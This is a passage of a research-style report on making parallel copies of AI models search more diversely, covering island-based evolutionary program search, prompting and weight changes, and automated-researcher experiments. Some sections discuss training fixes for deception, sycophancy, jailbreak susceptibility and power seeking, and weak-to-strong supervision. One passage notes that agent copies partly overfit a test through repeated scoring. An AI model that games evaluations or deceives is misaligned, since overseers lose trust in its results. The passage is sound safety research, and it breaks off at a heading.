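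The examples in the prompt make this worse. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the problem in feature engineering, the process of computing informative new variables from the columns of a data table. If the highest-scoring programs all take ratios of two columns, the prompt contains only ratios as examples, and the model proposes more of them. It may never try averages over time, even if these would be more useful. Agents in a discussion narrow their ideas in much the same way.

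### The island algorithm, step by step

The island model is older than language models. CodeEvolve's version builds on a genetic algorithm from 1990.

The islands usually all start with the same simple program. To create some variety, CodeEvolve prompts the model for several independent attempts on each island, and each attempt starts its own family of programs.

In each generation, every CodeEvolve island chooses a parent from its own population. It either refines a high-ranking parent, showing the model that parent's recent ancestors, or explores by picking a parent at random and having a model rewrite the instructions first. On three problems that Assumpção and colleagues analysed, exploration improved 42% to 59% of the weakest quarter of parents but at most 3% of the strongest. The system begins with 20% exploration and can raise this to 50% when progress stalls.

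The evaluator runs the model's new program within time and memory limits, and the island stores the program with its score. At set intervals, migration copies some good programs to other islands. Some systems also reset an island that has fallen behind or stopped improving.

```
give every island the starting program and some variants
repeat until the budget runs out:
    for each island:
        choose a parent, usually one with a high score
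        choose a few other programs as examples
        ask the model for an edited version of the parent
        run the new program, score it and store it
    every m generations:
        copy some good programs to neighbouring islands
    if an island has fallen behind or stagnated:
        reset it using a program from elsewhere
return the best program found
```

### How quickly one improvement spreads

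A small example shows how much migration slows the spread of an idea. Suppose that one of 100 programs becomes clearly better than the rest, that it and its descendants each leave twice as many offspring as other programs, and that nothing else improves. If this family makes up a share p of the population, its share in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The family's odds, p/(1 − p), therefore double in every generation. In a single population the odds start at 1 to 99, so the family makes up more than half of the population after seven generations and more than 99% after fourteen.

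An island model would split the 100 programs into five islands of 20, arranged in a ring. Every five generations, each island copies its best two programs to the next island, where they replace the two weakest. By generation 5 the family makes up 63% of its home island, so both migrants belong to it. It reaches the second island at generation 5, the third at 10, the fourth at 15 and the fifth at 20. The family starts on each new island with 2 of the 20 programs, or odds of 1 to 9, so it needs four more generations to become a majority there.

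| Arrangement of the 100 programs | Family reaches the last island | Family is a majority everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| One population | Not applicable | Generation 7 |
| Five islands, each sending to all the others | Generation 5 | Generation 9 |
| Five islands in a ring, sending both ways | Generation 10 | Generation 14 |
| Five islands in a ring, sending one way | Generation 20 | Generation 24 |
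| Five islands without migration | Never | Never |

In the one-way ring, the fifth island has 20 generations to develop its own design. But if the improvement was the best idea all along, the other four islands have spent 5, 10, 15 and 20 generations working from inferior programs. When all the islands send programs to one another, they gain almost no time for independent work, because the family takes them over only two generations later than it would take over a single population.

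### From periodic resets to adaptive migration

FunSearch kept its islands isolated for long periods between resets. At each reset, it emptied the worst-scoring half of the islands and restarted each of them with the best program from one of the surviving islands. An idea could therefore spread only to an island whose own programs had scored poorly.

AlphaEvolve also uses islands, but Google DeepMind has not released its code, so outside researchers cannot remove its islands to see what difference they make.

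CodeEvolve arranges its islands in a ring, and each island exchanges programs with both neighbours. An island never sends away its best program, which keeps the leading design on each island distinct. A program can leave its original island only once. These rules would slow the spread of an improvement even more than in the example above.

MadEvolve, first developed for cosmology, has five islands arranged in a ring. Every five generations, each island passes 10% of its best programs to its neighbour. A separate archive keeps the best programs from all the islands, so they survive resets and replacements. In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the system to Bitcoin trading, using a mixture of models from several companies.

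A fixed schedule sends programs to an island even while it is still making good progress on its own. Li and Ramakrishnan's system, TopoFE, waits to transfer programs until an island's average improvement over five generations is close to zero. Each of its five islands specialises in one kind of calculation, such as arithmetic or changes over time. TopoFE records how much past transfers between each pair of islands have helped, and uses this record to pick the most useful source for the stalled island. The language model then receives programs from both islands and writes a hybrid. For example, it might divide a seven-day average of sales by the sales figure from three days earlier, which combines a calculation over time with an arithmetic one.

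*TIDE* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adapts both what moves between islands and when it moves. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied discussion between agents.) TIDE designs algorithms for problems such as finding a short route through many cities. It compares the structure of programs on its six islands, ignoring comments and variable names. If two islands have similar programs, the best program from one replaces the worst on the other. If their programs differ, the model describes the source program's main idea in words, and the receiving island can use the idea without giving up its own design. When an island has made no progress for a long time, the model combines that island's best program with the best one found on any island.

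A company could use the same method with groups of copies. Groups with similar approaches would share code and settings, while groups with different approaches would exchange only short descriptions of what had worked. This would probably narrow their ideas less than a shared log of everything would, although TIDE tested the method only on programs.

### Keeping the best program of each kind

Most of these systems also use MAP-Elites, a method Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It sorts programs into cells by features the user chooses and keeps the best program in each cell, so a new program competes only with the one already in its cell.

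Suppose the features are code length and running time, each divided into low and high, which makes four cells. A short, slow program scores 2.90, and a long, fast one scores 2.70. Ranking by score alone might discard the second program, but MAP-Elites keeps it until another long, fast program scores higher. If the shorter design stops improving, the long, fast program can serve as a parent or an example.

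CodeEvolve keeps a separate archive like this on each island and by default sorts programs by score and running time. MadEvolve sorts them by code length, by how much they differ from a reference set of programs, and by score.

The method preserves variety only in the features someone chose. Two programs with different ideas compete for the same cell if they have similar lengths and running times. One idea can also fill several cells if it is written at several lengths. Research proposals would be harder to sort than programs. A company could classify them by topic or method, but a new direction might not fit any of its categories.

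### Tests that change the islands

Comparisons between complete systems show little about the effect of islands. CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported score on five of nine problems, and beat two open-source systems on six of nine, but AlphaEvolve and at least one of the open-source systems also use islands. Ablations are more useful because they remove or change only one part of a system.

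Assumpção and colleagues ran an ablation on the 32-circle problem with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model. They compared islands linked in a ring, islands that all exchanged programs with one another, and islands without migration. Only the ring beat AlphaEvolve's total radius of 2.93794. The fully linked islands did only slightly better on average than the isolated ones. That fits the worked example, in which linking all the islands comes close to merging them.

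This result is fragile because CodeEvolve's best score, 2.93957, was less than 0.1% above AlphaEvolve's. In a separate set of three runs with the complete system, two beat AlphaEvolve by about 0.06% and the third fell short by 0.16%. Whether an arrangement beats AlphaEvolve can therefore depend on luck. The finding that CodeEvolve needs MAP-Elites to beat AlphaEvolve has the same problem, since it comes from the same puzzle.

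Li and Ramakrishnan tested ten altered versions of TopoFE and averaged the results over 29 datasets. Merging the islands into a single population reduced performance the most. Islands that specialised in different kinds of calculation but never exchanged anything did better than islands filled at random. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to testing whether separate groups need different starting points, and it suggests that they do. Migration on a fixed schedule, or from randomly chosen islands, did worse than adaptive migration.

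TIDE's ablation replaced adaptive migration with random migration. This increased the excess over the shortest route from 4.76% to 8.00% for 50 cities and from 7.15% to 9.97% for 100 cities. On a task of packing 10,000 items into bins as they arrived, the excess over the best known result rose from 0.36% to 2.47%. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs for each figure. Every version had islands, so these results concern how islands should communicate, not whether to have them.

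There is less evidence on how to set the number of islands and the migration rate. Assumpção and colleagues recommend five islands and 200 generations for expensive models, ten islands and 250 generations for cheap ones, and a migration rate of 10% for both. These defaults worked on all their problems, but their ablations did not vary the number of islands or the migration rate. A fair test would also have to hold the total number of programs constant, since ten islands normally produce twice as many as five.

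### Where islands made little difference

Islands helped least on easy problems. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, TopoFE classified 99.93% correctly, compared with 99.99% for an older method that uses no language model. On a large census dataset, TopoFE beat the same method by 0.01 percentage points. TopoFE's record of past transfers showed almost no difference between routes on the tic-tac-toe data, so adaptive migration had little information to use.

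TIDE's adaptive migration made little difference on the largest routing problem, which had 200 cities. The excess was 10.65%, compared with 10.73% for random migration. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the benefit disappeared.

A strong starting point can also make the arrangement of islands less important. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) distributed a pool of programs from earlier runs among new islands in three ways: randomly, by grouping similar programs on the same island, and by grouping them while also sharing some of the best programs across islands. With the full pool, all three performed about equally well because the best program was already hard to improve. When they removed the top 20% of the programs, random distribution reached a worse final result than grouping with some sharing. They tried this on only one mathematical problem.

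A company could see the same pattern. Separate groups of copies would add little if an earlier project had already found a nearly optimal method, and more if the company had only a mixed collection of mediocre methods.

### How far islands resemble research groups

In the analogy with science, each island is a laboratory, migration is publication, and resetting an island is like closing a failing laboratory and giving its space to a more successful one. Unlike most laboratories, islands can test a new idea within minutes and get a score that everyone accepts.

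CodeEvolve's best run on the 32-circle problem used ten islands for 100 generations, or up to 1,000 programs. It cost $2.10 in model use and took 2.2 hours, with each program limited to 60 seconds. If each test were a training run that cost $1,000, the same search would cost up to $1 million. A company could afford fewer generations, and if the islands passed programs slowly around a ring, the search might end before an improvement reached the last island.

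Unreliable scores can also cause the system to spread a program to other islands because it was lucky, not because it is better. If 1,000 equally good programs receive scores with random, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations too high.

MadEvolve's trading experiments show how evolutionary search can overfit the data used to score programs. Kvasiuk and colleagues scored each program by its simulated profit on 2024 data, then tested the best one on 2025 data. One run tried 990 programs over 14.6 hours. In the most ambitious run, the best program earned $1.855 million on the 2024 data but only $724,000, or 39% as much, on the 2025 data. The original, unevolved program earned less on the 2024 data and kept 57% of that profit in 2025. Part of both declines came from the 2025 test period being shorter. The evolved program still earned far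 more than the original on the 2025 data, so the search had found some real improvements as well as lucky fits to the 2024 data. Early runs had overfitted so badly that the researchers limited how many adjustable numbers each program could contain.

Copies doing machine-learning research also get noisy scores, so they would need to repeat promising experiments on new data before sharing the results. These repeats add to the compute each generation needs.

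Islands can't correct the preferences that all the copies share. Isolation protects an unusual direction if an island happens to find one, but it doesn't make the model more likely to suggest one. TopoFE reduces this problem by assigning each island a different kind of calculation, which requires knowing in advance which kinds are useful.

Yang and colleagues found a way to reduce repetition that takes less compute. They compared requesting several distinct programs in one response with requesting the same number separately from an identical context. On one mathematical problem, with about 800 programs in each run, the joint requests reached an average score of 0.331 and the separate ones 0.347, where lower is better. A model writing several programs in one response can see its earlier suggestions and avoid repeating them, which separate copies cannot do.

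The underlying probabilities change only if the weights change. *MIGRATE* (Phan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights during the search by training the model on its new answers, its best earlier answers and variations on those. This shifts the model towards answers that have already scored well, which could make it better at the problem but narrow what it proposes.

### Why an experiment failed

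Selection by score also discards information about failures. A promising program with a misplaced bracket and a hopeless one that crashes can both score zero. A human researcher would fix the first and abandon the second, but a system that uses only scores treats them the same.

Newer systems partly answer this objection. CodeEvolve gives failed programs a score of zero but keeps their error messages for later prompts. TopoFE has the model summarise which kinds of program an island has accepted and rejected. CUCo (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes code that lets several graphics chips calculate and communicate at the same time. It goes further than the other two by having a separate agent read the error messages or timings after each attempt and write a diagnosis. The next prompt includes this diagnosis, along with similar failed programs as warnings.

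On one task, 20 rounds of simply asking a model to improve its code reduced the running time from 144 to 142.3 milliseconds, while CUCo reached 118.1 within three generations. Varadharajan and colleagues changed many things at once, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the diagnoses or the islands. The diagnoses also come from a language model, so if it misdiagnoses a certain kind of failure, every island may receive the same bad advice.

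TIDE provides more direct evidence that a good idea can score poorly. Language models often give a promising algorithm poor numerical settings, so TIDE tunes the numbers in its more competitive programs before selecting which to keep. Without this step, the excess on 50-city routes rose from 4.76% to 8.01%, about as much as with random migration.

The agents in the shadow evaluations also gave up on ambitious ideas too early. The remedy is to give a promising idea a fair trial before scoring it. This is easy for a company to justify when a trial takes a minute, but much harder when it takes a week on thousands of chips.

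## Ways to make copies of a model differ

Separating groups of copies adds little variety if every group starts with the same preferences, so a company that wants more must also make the copies differ. The simplest method is to make their choice of words more random, and the most thorough is to give them different weights.

### Temperature

Operators control the randomness of word choice with a setting called temperature. If a model gives word i a probability of $p_i$ at the usual temperature of 1, the probability at temperature T is

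$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 changes these to about 81% and 19%. Temperature affects every word, including those needed to keep a sentence coherent, so the text can become incoherent before the ideas become much more varied.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o propose ten fitness products in each of 99 separate sessions. They sorted the products by fitness goal, psychological need and physical form, which allows 810 combinations. The sessions covered 89 combinations at a temperature of 1 and 97 at 1.5, while 99 people covered more than 200. At a temperature of 2, much of the text was too garbled to classify.

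### Personas and revision

Deng and colleagues give two reasons for this gap. People start with different knowledge, whereas sessions of one model all start with the same knowledge. Early ideas in a session also constrain later ones, as they do for people.

A persona addresses the first problem by changing the model's probabilities from the first idea onwards. Randomly chosen ordinary personas, such as an ink chemist or a retired politician, raised the number of combinations to 208, the same number that people covered. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs reached only 164, perhaps because the model associates them all with similar products.

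But the ordinary personas made each session narrower. Each further idea added an average of 0.88 new categories, compared with 1.02 without a persona. To counter this, the researchers had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expand them into full ideas. Across 83 sessions, this procedure raised the default model's total from 85 combinations to 152. Adding personas raised it to 240, compared with 196 for 83 people. People who followed a similar procedure did no better than those who did not.

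These are large gains, but the researchers did not measure whether the ideas were good. Consumer products also suit the method unusually well, because almost any way of life suggests some need. An ink chemist persona is less obviously useful for research on training language models, and a persona doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

### Asking for unlike answers

A prompt can also ask for originality directly. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. This prompt and another about a poet with startling imagery spread the answers' embeddings much more widely. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea did fall from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify.

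Another approach, which TurboEvolve also used, is to ask for many answers at once. A well-known version is verbalized sampling, in which the model also states a probability for each answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did no better than asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities, and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Translating a prompt into several languages and pooling the results may also help. A survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), cites work in which this increased variety more than temperature did.

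### Different reading, and a choice among candidates

Copies can also differ in what they have read and in the notes they keep from earlier work. Xu, Wang and colleagues (not the Xu and colleagues who studied flat teams) tested something similar in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026). They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 profiles of 95 real AI researchers and asked for a research direction to suit each one. The brief profiles contained a biography and publication titles. The detailed ones also drew on abstracts and described the person's line of research, the tools they had built and the problems they had left open.

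More detailed profiles did not reduce overlap. The average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.704 with brief profiles and 0.706 with detailed ones. This suggests that adding detail to the profiles will not, by itself, make copies differ more. It doesn't show that different reading has no effect, because every condition used different profiles.

Choosing among several candidates helped more. The researchers' system, DivAlign, generates five directions for each person and repeatedly picks the one with the highest value of

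$$A(r,d) - \lambda \max_{d' \in S} \text{sim}(d,d')$$

where A(r,d) is how well direction d fits researcher r, S is the set of directions already chosen, sim is cosine similarity and λ is 0.2. Suppose one candidate has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.9 to a direction already in the set. It scores 0.62, and loses to a candidate with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.5, which scores 0.66.

Picking the best-fitting candidate for each person separately gave a nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.663. Adding the overlap penalty lowered it to 0.608 and barely changed the average fit (0.774 to 0.773). Some of that drop is expected, because the penalty and the test use the same kind of similarity score. The fit scores also came from a language model. As a partial check, 16 AI researchers compared sets of directions without knowing which method produced them, and more often preferred DivAlign's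 for breadth, distinctness and quality. But they compared DivAlign with the brief-profile method, so their preferences don't show how much the penalty contributed.

Two other results are discouraging for a company with thousands of strong copies. Directions overlapped more as the number of researchers grew from 20 to 95, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced more similar directions than Haiku. The penalty removed most of the difference between the two models. But it requires a selector that sees every choice, which loses some of the independence that separate groups would have.

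### Different models

Different models have different weights from the start. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of using different models with that of assigning personas. Groups of two to 16 agents, running on three small open-weight models, answered benchmark questions and voted. Identical agents reached at most 65.5% accuracy on average. Giving them personas raised the peak to 66.0%, using different models raised it to 71.5%, and doing both raised it to 76.9%. Two agents that differed in both ways did slightly better than 16 identical ones.

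On a set of science questions, giving agents different personas made their reasoning look more varied than using different models did. The effective number of distinct answers, calculated like the Vendi score, rose from 1.20 to 1.35 with personas and to 1.25 with different models. But accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points with personas, compared with 2.5 with different models. The figures for identical agents are averages over all three models, so part of the gain from mixing models may come from adding a better one. A company that already uses its best model for every copy would not get that part of the gain.

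*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested mixing models in a MAP-Elites evolutionary search. The programs competed in Core War, a game in which each program tries to crash the others inside a simulated computer. Four searches ran in parallel. After each round, each search sent its best program to the other three, which used it as an opponent and stored it if it filled an empty cell in their archives. The four searches either all ran on the same model or each ran on a different one: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The baseline was a single search with the same total number of model calls.

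The four mixed searches together filled 80.6% of the cells, compared with 63.0% for the single search and 59.0% for four searches on the same model. Mixing models therefore broadened the search, while running more copies of the same model did not.

Mixing models did less to improve the best programs. Donaghy and Rastogi measured how often these programs won or tied against programs written by people. The Haiku search improved from 54% when all four searches used Haiku to 70% in the mixed group. The Sonnet search, the strongest, improved only from 82.5% to 85%, well within the variation between runs. A table gives the mixed group the highest combined score for breadth and quality, but a graph's caption says searches using the same model scored highest. The experiment used one game and few runs. It supports mixing models to widen a search, but gives less reason to expect a better top program.

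### Whether models from different companies are different enough

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Tang and Yang found that these models produce similar research ideas. The models also often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The random baseline is a low bar, since a tempting wrong answer would attract people too. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, with more accurate models sharing more of their errors even when they came from different companies.

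Other studies report correlations between errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers judgements of which of two answers is better. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares models across 62 tasks. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for effective reviewers to a pair, which gives 2/(1 + ρ).

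| Pair | Task | Correlation of errors | Independent members the pair is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from one small model | Estimates | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Two different small models | Estimates | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Two of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Two Gemini models | Judging answers | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| Two leading models from different companies | Judging answers | 0.42 | 1.41 |
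| A leading model and an open-weight one | Judging answers | 0.07 | 1.87 |
| Claude and Gemini | 62 tasks | 0.12 | 1.79 |

Different models are clearly better than copies for making estimates, but thirty answers from different models are still equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, compared with 0.77 for the models. The result for Claude and Gemini on the 62 tasks is an exception, and the same study found an average correlation of 0.90 among eight other models. A company would therefore have to measure the correlation on its own kind of problem.

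When models judged answers, a panel of several companies' leading models was no more independent than a panel of several Gemini models. Adding open-weight models made the panel more independent, but those models were less accurate, and the most independent panel did not always give the most accurate vote.

### Changing the weights

Post-training can narrow the range of a model's answers, and researchers have tried to reverse this. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of a post-trained model with the same layers from before post-training. This made answers to open-ended questions more varied in all three model families tested while keeping them precise. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusted weights linked to creative thinking and found smaller effects, with repetition within a model falling by 2.4% on one test and 5.5% on another.

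Developers can also reward variety during training. Donaghy and Rastogi point to DARLING, a method that rewards answers for quality and for differing from one another. On creative writing, it improved quality and novelty compared with rewarding quality alone. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to vary its answers on request, which preserved variety through later training on mathematics and code.

All of these methods widen the range of one model, so the copies remain identical, but the methods could still help a great deal. In the earlier example with two favourite directions, cutting each favourite's share from 45% to 25% would raise the number of directions that 100 isolated copies cover from about 11.5 to about 41.

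Fine-tuning copies separately on different material goes further. With continual learning, a copy's weights would keep changing as it worked, so copies on different projects would gradually become less alike, as human colleagues do. This could give them varied experience, which notes in a context cannot provide.

### Whether AI teams could become more varied than human ones

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, calls the current similarity of copies a "severe limitation". He argues that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks that investment in fine-tuning and continual learning should eventually make AI teams more cognitively diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much more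 malleable than brains.

The evidence for the first half of this argument is good. Copies' research ideas cluster, and their errors can correlate at 0.91. The limitation depends partly on how people use the copies, since GPT-4o produced more varied ideas for fitness products than humans did when personas and revision were used. It is less clear that such prompts can change which research directions a model rates as promising.

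The second half is a forecast supported mostly by indirect evidence. Developers can change the range of a model's answers by changing its weights, and using different weights widened the search in Core War. Neither result shows that one company's variants would disagree productively about research, as Einstein and Bohr did.

Recent models have also become less varied. When Deng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the first ideas of ten sessions covered 4.2 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. They suggest that training for reliability may be pushing models toward similar starting points. Developers have mostly trained for reliability and not for variety, so this doesn't refute Trammell, but it does mean that better models will not become more varied without deliberate effort. A company would also need to know which differences are useful, which is harder to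 score than whether a program runs.

### What variety costs

A mixed group usually includes weaker members, and they do the most harm when the group votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but each question had four options, so at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about as often. Weaker members do less harm in a search with a reliable test, because one good idea from any member is enough.

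Assigning models to suitable jobs also helps. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), one model checked the work while two others searched and answered. Replacing those two with smaller models barely changed performance and cut the cost by 41.8%.

Coordination becomes harder when members work at different speeds. Donaghy and Rastogi note that a model on a laptop may take ten seconds to respond, while a leading commercial model takes under two. If all four searches had to finish each round together, the faster ones would have to wait for the slowest, so the researchers let each search send and collect programs whenever it was ready.

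Copies that differ also exchange what they learn less easily than identical copies do. Trammell thinks the ease of exchange between identical copies could make automated researchers much easier to coordinate than people. Separately trained variants can still share code and notes, but they can pick up what another variant has learned in its weights only through similar training, which makes them more alike again.

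Specialised copies would also be less able to take over one another's projects. In a pilot with 24 researchers, Xu and colleagues found that a research direction's average fit fell from 0.765 for the intended researcher to 0.594 for the others, mainly because the others lacked the right skills and background. A company could limit this loss by training a few dozen variants and running many identical copies of each, so that most handovers are between copies with the same weights.

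## Experiments with parallel agents on machine-learning research

A wide range of ideas is useful only if it leads to better results. Experiments on ideas alone, such as Chen and colleagues' comparison of 10,000 research proposals, cannot show whether it does. Since late 2025, several research teams have let AI agents run machine-learning experiments and scored the results. Two of the most informative studies come from Anthropic, and their results seem to conflict on whether a company should give its copies different directions.

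### Nine copies on one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem, weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, and the main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

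The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{method}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's test score, $a_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and $a_{\text{method}}$ is the strong model's score after learning from the weak model with the method being tested. If these are 60%, 80% and 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

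Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy chose its own experiments and ran them in a separate computing environment, but all could post findings to a shared forum and download one another's code.

The copies' advantage is probably real, but 0.97 overstates it. The copies could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test data. The human baseline also came from tuning earlier methods, not from spending five days inventing new ones.

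### Assigned and unassigned directions

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine copies. Each copy on one team received a different, deliberately vague research direction, while copies on the other team chose their own. The team with assigned directions improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR (performance gap recovered).

The researchers also had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from labels it produced itself), data filtering and changes to the loss function. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the copies' current choices. This is the evenness score that Chen, Zhao and Cohan used for types of idea, but in bits rather than scaled to a maximum of 1. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine copies work in one family and 3.17 bits if each works in a different one. If six try self-training, two filter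 data and one changes the loss function, the entropy is 1.22 bits, equivalent to an even split among about 2.3 families.

The unassigned copies soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, while the assigned copies stayed spread out. This is good evidence that copies can converge while doing research as well as while proposing it. Both teams had a forum, so it is unclear whether the unassigned copies converged because of their identical weights, because they read one another's results, or both.

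Each condition also had only one team. The published uncertainty bands treat the nine copies as independent, but one copy's lucky early result could have influenced the other eight through the forum.

The copies found several quite different methods that worked. One searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that tracked the truth, and reached a PGR of 0.93. Another estimated which of the weak model's labels were wrong and corrected them (0.78). A third selected training examples by several criteria, including whether their labels agreed with those of similar examples (0.75). The researchers had expected many of the directions to fail.

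In earlier trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the copies to carry out, which worked much worse than giving them vague directions. A disproportionate share of the ideas involved self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate reduced this imbalance but did not remove it. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and a copy committed to one of them wasted computing time that it would otherwise have spent on something else. These observations come from development runs, not a controlled comparison.

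### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen (a different Chen), Wen and Kirchner described a larger project in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They studied ten ways models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it in a small open-weight model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip.

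Before the copies started, four other agents wrote a literature survey that all five copies could read. The copies also had a forum and a leaderboard. They were scored on three to five benchmarks per failure. Each benchmark measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed, so an improvement from 60% to 70% counted as a quarter. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark.

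The copies made progress on all ten failures, including on benchmarks they never saw. They beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the copies' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The copies proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures, and most of the methods for any one failure were variations on a single technique. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this similarity to the dominant literature on each failure.

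They also conclude that breadth of exploration did not correlate with performance, because diversity stayed flat or declined slightly during the runs while scores rose. This is weak evidence, since they plotted the best score so far, which can never fall. Their data could also suggest the opposite, because the copies reached on average about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, before many of the teams settled on one technique. But the first improvements are usually the easiest, so neither pattern shows what diversity contributed.

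Another experiment on sycophancy gives a better reason to think that agreement did little harm. It suggests that the copies had all chosen the technique that mattered most, self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate an improved version of itself. When the researchers limited the copies to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences are large.

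The most direct test of diversity used jailbreaks. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one human idea that all five copies shared, and seven received a different human idea for each copy. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score, but the differences were within the margin of error.

Different starting ideas were not enough to keep connected copies apart for long. Early in the runs, teams with five ideas had an entropy of 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for teams with one shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. The experiment cannot show whether the teams would have done better if they had stayed apart.

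### Why the studies disagree

Chance may explain some of the disagreement. The April comparison used one team per condition, and when Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated a condition in August, identical set-ups produced considerably different results. Their jailbreak experiment had seven teams per condition, so its failure to find a benefit is more reliable than April's single success, at least for that problem.

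The type of direction probably matters too. A vague direction lets a copy keep looking for a version that works, while a specific idea may be wrong in its details. In August, the copies received complete proposals, with instructions to implement them faithfully first and to drop them if something else was clearly better. The copies could see a leaderboard, and they soon dropped the proposals. This result agrees with the April team's experience of specific ideas. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) similarly found that extra ideas, from people or from AI, did not consistently improve the results of agents using older models on machine-learning research problems.

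The August copies also had the literature survey, which may have pointed all of them to the same established technique and made it good enough that further directions added little. In single runs without internet access, the best score was 29.4% with the survey and 20.7% without it. But this comparison didn't measure the variety of methods, so the idea that the survey narrowed them is a guess.

The April and August problems were different. Existing methods had reached a PGR of only 0.23 in April, so most of the possible gain remained. The August failures had well-studied remedies, and on sycophancy one kind of remedy worked far better than the others. If the best approach is already known, assigning copies to other approaches mostly wastes their time. This agrees with the simulations in which separate groups did better only on rugged problems.

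The scoring may have widened the difference. In August, an unusual method that fixed one benchmark but left another unchanged scored zero, so the copies had little reason to develop it. In April, a partial success received a partial score.

The model's generation is the hardest explanation to assess, because neither study ran both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on the same problem. Opus 4.8 may need less help choosing a direction. On jailbreaks and one other failure, its copies switched techniques mid-run when another performed better. But newer generations have not made obviously more varied choices. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten frontier models the same six-day job, post-training a base model, and they used similar recipes.

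The studies suggest that assigned directions help when they are broad, when the copies keep to them, and when the known methods are poor. A company could test this by giving several teams of copies of the same model vague directions for a whole run, on both an open problem and a well-studied one.

### Varied ideas as insurance

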